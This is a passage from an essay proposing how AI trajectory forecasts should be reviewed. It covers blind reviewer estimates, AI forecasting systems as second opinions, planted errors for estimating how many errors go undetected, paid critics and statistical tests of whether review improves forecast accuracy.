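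None of the experiments behind these steps used a trajectory report. Experiments with planted errors have repeatedly shown how many mistakes reviewers miss, but nobody has tested whether planting errors improves a forecast. The case for named checkers rests on the speed-up bug in *AI 2027*, which was found by running the model backwards, and on the astrophysics test in which an AI reviewer found more citation errors when it had to fetch the cited works. The case for paying critics is closer to a guess. titotal showed what a determined critic can find, but nobody has compared paid critics with ordinary reviewers.

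Sarma and colleagues have already proposed parts of this process. They want independent bodies to challenge the core assumptions of influential models, test how much the results change when the inputs do, and compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive. They think AI forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as climate and economic models. Their recommendation is mainly for funders and institutions, but a team writing a single report could carry out the eight steps itself.

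### A report with ten forecasts

Suppose three authors finish a draft on 1 March 2027. It has 60 pages, a model with six key parameters, and ten yes-or-no forecasts. They appoint a coordinator who wrote none of it. That day they also send the outside grader the code, the ten probabilities and the exact wording of the questions, and the grader keeps them unopened until review ends.

A forecast written as a story still needs a separate list of probabilities. AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that a scenario follows one path and can't show which parts its writers are confident about, since phrases like "with 38% probability" would make the story read badly. It also warns that people rate an event as more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Authors could check themselves for this effect by recording their probabilities before and after writing the story.

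The coordinator then sends the ten questions to twelve reviewers, without the draft. Each reviewer spends about three hours and returns a probability and a sentence of reasoning for each question. Four AI forecasting systems answer the same questions. The reviewers see the authors' forecasts only after all these answers are in. The last column of the table below shows the authors' forecasts after the whole review.

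| Event and deadline | Draft | Reviewers' median | AI systems' median | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI completes 60-hour software tasks 80% of the time, end of 2027 | 70% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2. Two AI companies together reach $300 billion in annualised revenue, end of 2027 | 60% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 3. US law requires outside tests of new models, end of 2027 | 20% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
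| 4. A leading AI company employs no human programmers, end of 2028 | 40% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| 5. A training run uses ten times today's record computing power, end of 2028 | 80% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 6. US unemployment exceeds 7%, end of 2028 | 35% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| 7. US regulators approve a drug designed by AI, end of 2028 | 30% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 8. A government orders a company to pause training, end of 2029 | 25% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
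| 9. A Chinese model tops a named public ranking, end of 2029 | 30% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| 10. AI runs a company's research without human direction, end of 2029 | 65% | 40% | 35% | 60% |

The authors don't have to adopt the reviewers' median. They may know more about AI research than the reviewers, and on the tenth question they moved by only five points. But a reader can see that twelve people who had not read the draft gave that event a 40% chance, and can look for the authors' reason for staying at 60%.

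While the estimates come in, two programmers examine the code, one researcher checks the data and the cited sources, and three specialists check two parameters each. Each reviewer's name appears next to the part they checked. The programmers run the model backwards to 2022, start it from a task length near zero, remove the speed-up from AI, and halve and double every parameter. Outsiders ran the first two tests on the *AI 2027* model after its publication.

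Stories should also be tested with extreme inputs. AI Futures Project suggests asking what would happen if alignment were much harder than the writers expect, or if China had time to build its own chip industry. It also checks whether everyone in the story follows their incentives. For example, a country that signs an agreement to stop racing will probably look for ways to break it. The group thinks outside reviewers are useful for finding points that the writers have glossed over without noticing.

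Before the full draft goes out, the coordinator and one author plant eight errors in the review copies, four in the text and four in the code. They leave the ten forecasts alone. Suppose reviewers find five of the eight and also report 12 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 are about five eighths of the total, so

estimated genuine errors = 12 / (5/8) ≈ 19

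and about seven remain. Eight planted errors give only a rough figure. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 24% to 91%, so the number remaining could be anything from one to 37. Genuine errors may also be harder to find, particularly omissions, which are difficult to plant.

The coordinator picks two of the twelve reviewers as critics, the ones whose estimates were furthest above and furthest below the draft's, so that the authors can't choose lenient critics. Each critic is paid for 20 hours to criticize the report and gets up to 1,500 words in it, which the authors may answer but not edit. The pay should not depend on whether anyone changes their mind, because a critic who convinces nobody can still show readers where the disagreement lies. The persuasion tournament rewarded people for convincing one another, and few changed their views.

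The work adds up as follows.

| Who | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Invitations, AI systems, planted errors, disclosure table | 40 |
| 12 reviewers | Estimates, 3 hours each | 36 |
| 6 of the reviewers | Reading the whole text, 6 hours each | 36 |
| 2 programmers | Code and extreme inputs, 12 hours each | 24 |
| 1 researcher | Data and sources | 10 |
| 3 specialists | Two parameters each, 4 hours each | 12 |
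| 2 critics | Replies, 20 hours each | 40 |
| Outside grader | Wording of questions, later scoring | 10 |
| 3 authors | Corrections and answers, 20 hours each | 60 |
| **Total** | | **268** |

At $100 an hour, the 208 hours of work by people other than the authors would cost $20,800. That is a lot of money for three authors, but an ordinary open comment review may take at least as much labour. If each of the hundred readers of *AI 2027* spent three hours on a draft, they spent 300 hours in total, almost none of it on the timelines model.

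### What a reader would see

The published report would carry a disclosure table near the front.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many people did the authors ask to review? | 45 |
| How many declined or did not reply? | 25 |
| How many agreed but sent nothing? | 2 |
| How many sent estimates or comments? | 18 |
| How many gave estimates before seeing the draft? | 12 |
| How many read the whole text? | 8 |
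| How many ran the code? | 3 |
| How many parameters had a named checker? | 6 of 6 |
| How many planted errors did reviewers find? | 3 of 4 in the text, 2 of 4 in the code |
| How many genuine errors did they report, and how many did the authors correct? | 12 and 10 |
| How many reviewers work with the authors or share a funder? | 4 |
| How many people did the authors ask for a recommendation? | 6 |
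| How many gave one, and for what? | 2, both for the importance of the subject |

This report's cover could accurately say "reviewed by 18 experts." The table also shows that three of them ran the code and that nobody has recommended the report's dates. A note below the table explains why the authors left two reported errors uncorrected.

An informative review process would also publish the forecasts from before and after review, along with the scoring rules. The grader would settle in advance which source decides each question, what happens if that source disappears, and what day the question closes. Without such rules, authors whose forecasts miss can look for a better measure afterward, as the AI Futures Project considered doing for public attention to AI.

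Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows that publishing forecasts in this form is practical. It lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems side by side, with the reasons that the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch supplied. It also gives the date of its Metaculus snapshot and the date each question resolved, so readers can tell which forecasts came before the outcome was known.

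### AI systems as independent reviewers

An AI forecasting system searches the web for evidence on a question, runs one or more language models on what it finds and returns a probability. Hiring superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), while an AI system will answer almost any question immediately. Authors could therefore get a second opinion from an AI system on all ten forecasts, and on a hundred smaller ones that human reviewers don't have time for.

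AI systems are now about as good as very good human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with two kinds of question: those based on data series such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI system had done before.

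The human scores in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

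Metaculus avoids the problem by paying a team of ten experienced forecasters, its "Pros", to compete again each season. It compares their combined forecasts with those of the ten best AI systems, on a scale where zero means the two groups did equally well and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | AI team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
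| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring figure comes from 99 shared questions, and Metaculus gives it a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The summer gap, reported on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places on the summer leaderboard. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and AI systems, five AI systems were in the top ten in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of these systems, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

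Using more AI systems helps only up to a point. In the spring, teams of two to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse because they included weaker systems. In the summer, all 274 systems combined scored −12.08. The coordinator in the example therefore uses four strong systems.

#### Whether they only copy

ForecastBench supplies a market price with each of its market questions, taken ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system could score well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, measured how much the systems improve on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and after a correction for multiple tests, none scored significantly better. The Forecasting Research Institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the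 price they scored 68.1, lower than the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting it unchanged.

So most of those models' accuracy came from the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, and the superforecasters had seen it too. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't show how a system produced the forecast. Outside teams don't publish what their systems were shown, and a system could also have looked up a live price itself.

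In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested language models without showing them the market price. Every two days, they recorded what four web search services returned for 150 open questions, and they gave the models these results after the outcomes were known. With the evidence from one service, the four main models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244 on their last forecast before each event, while the market did better, at 0.176. Without any search results, all four did worse than always forecasting 50%. These were single models reading fixed evidence, though, and purpose-built systems can search further.

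AI systems don't have to copy forecasts from markets or human experts. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that forecasts company mergers and significantly outperforms the probabilities implied by market prices, although some of its documents mention those prices. On Metaculus, the organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the AI systems, so the close results can't come from copying them.

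Most questions in a trajectory report have no market price, but an AI system that searches the web will find *AI 2027* and its critics, and may repeat the opinions the human reviewers already hold. The coordinator should ask for one run with other people's forecasts removed, and print the sources each system used. It also helps to choose systems that search differently. Tao and colleagues found that four in five pages were each returned by just one of the four search services. Changing the service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 between the best and worst of the four models.

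AI reviewers may also make the same errors as a text's writers. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the study by Sarma and colleagues, while people directed, checked and revised the work. An AI reviewer built on one of those models would be bad at spotting what the draft left out.

#### Whether they work over longer periods

Most of the questions in these tests resolve within weeks or months. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) looked for situations where stronger models forecast worse, and found one that resembles AI progress. They gave models data on things like epidemics, housing bubbles and hyperinflation, where growth speeds up but may suddenly reverse. The models forecast a range of values instead of a yes or no.

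In forecasts of American measles data from before the vaccine, models with greater general ability tended to be more accurate two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64) but less accurate twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The stronger models raised the top of their forecast range to follow the growth and missed by more when it stopped. On data that grew linearly and then fell, the stronger models did better, as usual. When asked about Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

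In a strategy game that the researchers simulated, stronger models did worse than weaker ones at forecasting the full range of outcomes, but got better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions. A review that collects only probabilities for events could therefore miss this weakness. So for quantities such as revenue or task length, the coordinator should ask AI systems for a low, middle and high estimate and have the grader score all three.

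Computing power, revenue and task length all show the kind of accelerating growth that misled these models, but so far forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in the early summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. An AI reviewer may therefore be too confident that a curve will continue and too doubtful that AI will do something new. Trajectory reports also include forecasts of what will happen if some earlier event occurs. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

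For now, the AI systems' estimates belong in a separate column, as in the example, so that readers and the grader can compare them with the human reviewers' estimates. Averaging the two sets would be premature because the AI systems don't yet have a track record on long-range forecasts.

### How to test the process

The ten forecasts can't show whether the review worked. If events 1, 2 and 5 happen and the others don't, the reviewed forecasts will have a mean Brier score 0.016 lower than the drafts, a modest improvement. If event 10 happens as well, the improvement falls to 0.006, so one outcome in 2029 would remove most of it. News that arrived during the review could also have caused some of the changes.

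A fair test needs two forecasts of each question from the same day, one with review and one without. Two of the authors could forecast every question separately, and a coin toss for each question could decide which of them reads the reviewers' estimates and comments. Both would see the same news and have the same time to reconsider. The coin toss keeps the better forecaster from always being the reviewed one. The gain from review on each question is the unreviewed forecast's squared error minus the reviewed forecast's.

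The number of questions this takes depends on the size of the average gain g and on the standard deviation s of the gains:

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / g)²

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power). With g = 0.02 and s = 0.10, N is (2.8 × 5)² = 196. With 100 questions, the expected gain would be two standard errors above zero, and the test would miss it almost half the time.

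| Average gain in Brier score | Questions needed if s = 0.065 | Questions needed if s = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 331 | 784 |
| 0.02 | 83 | 196 |
| 0.03 | 37 | 88 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 32 |

Nobody has measured s for review, but Dominus provides a check on the guess. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval implies that the difference between the two scores on each question had a standard deviation of about 0.065. s may be higher for a trajectory report, because its authors and reviewers often disagree by more than superforecasters and markets do.

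In a simpler design, a coin flip decides whether each question is reviewed, and the authors give one revised forecast per question. This design needs about four times as many questions because the grader would compare the average improvement of two separate groups, and both averages are uncertain.

Covering 196 questions takes 20 reports with ten forecasts each, and more if forecasts in the same report succeed or fail together. If the gains within a report have a correlation of 0.1, ten questions count as 10/1.9, or about 5.3, independent ones, and the test needs 38 reports. No single group will write that many, so groups would have to agree on common wording, one scoring rule and a shared file of results. They would also need questions that resolve within a year or so, as well as long-term ones. A standing panel such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could move faster by showing reviewers'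 comments to a random half of its members on each question.

Testing AI systems on old questions whose answers are known, with and without reviewers' comments, would avoid the wait but is unreliable because new searches can reveal the answers. Tao and colleagues searched again after 60 of their questions had settled, using filters meant to exclude later pages. Depending on the search service, the results still practically revealed the answer to between 43% and 92% of the questions, partly because websites update old pages without changing the date. With one service's filtered results, a model's Brier score was 0.080, compared with 0.224 using what had been available at the time. If a coordinator saves every search result on the day of the review, later researchers can avoid this problem by rerunning the AI reviewers on the same evidence.

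### Delay, leaks and publishing first

The full process would take about six weeks. If task length doubles every 4.5 months, it would grow by about a quarter during the review, and the authors could correct for that on the last day. It would nearly triple over the seven months that the Centre for Future Generations spent on its drafts. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. A review that ends after the forecasts have stopped being useful has failed, however many errors it finds.

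Leaks are a smaller problem, but planted errors make them worse, because a leaked copy would spread false figures under the authors' names. A notice on every page that the copy contains deliberate errors would reduce the harm. It would also make readers look harder, so their detection rate would be a poorer guide to how many errors reviewers catch without a warning. Before publication, the coordinator compares the final text and code with the clean originals to make sure none of the eight errors remains.

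The best alternative is to publish immediately and let critics respond, as Mowshowitz recommends. This takes little effort and worked for *AI 2027*, but an obscure report might wait years for a critic like titotal.

Authors in a hurry could combine the two. The twelve reviewers' estimates and the programmers' tests take 60 hours in total and could be finished within a week. The authors could then publish a draft of the report with the ten forecasts, the scoring rules and a date for the revised version, and pay the critics while the public reads it. They would have to drop the planted errors, since nobody should knowingly publish false statements. The reviewers have to give their separate estimates before publication, because afterwards many of the people best qualified to give one will have seen the authors' numbers.
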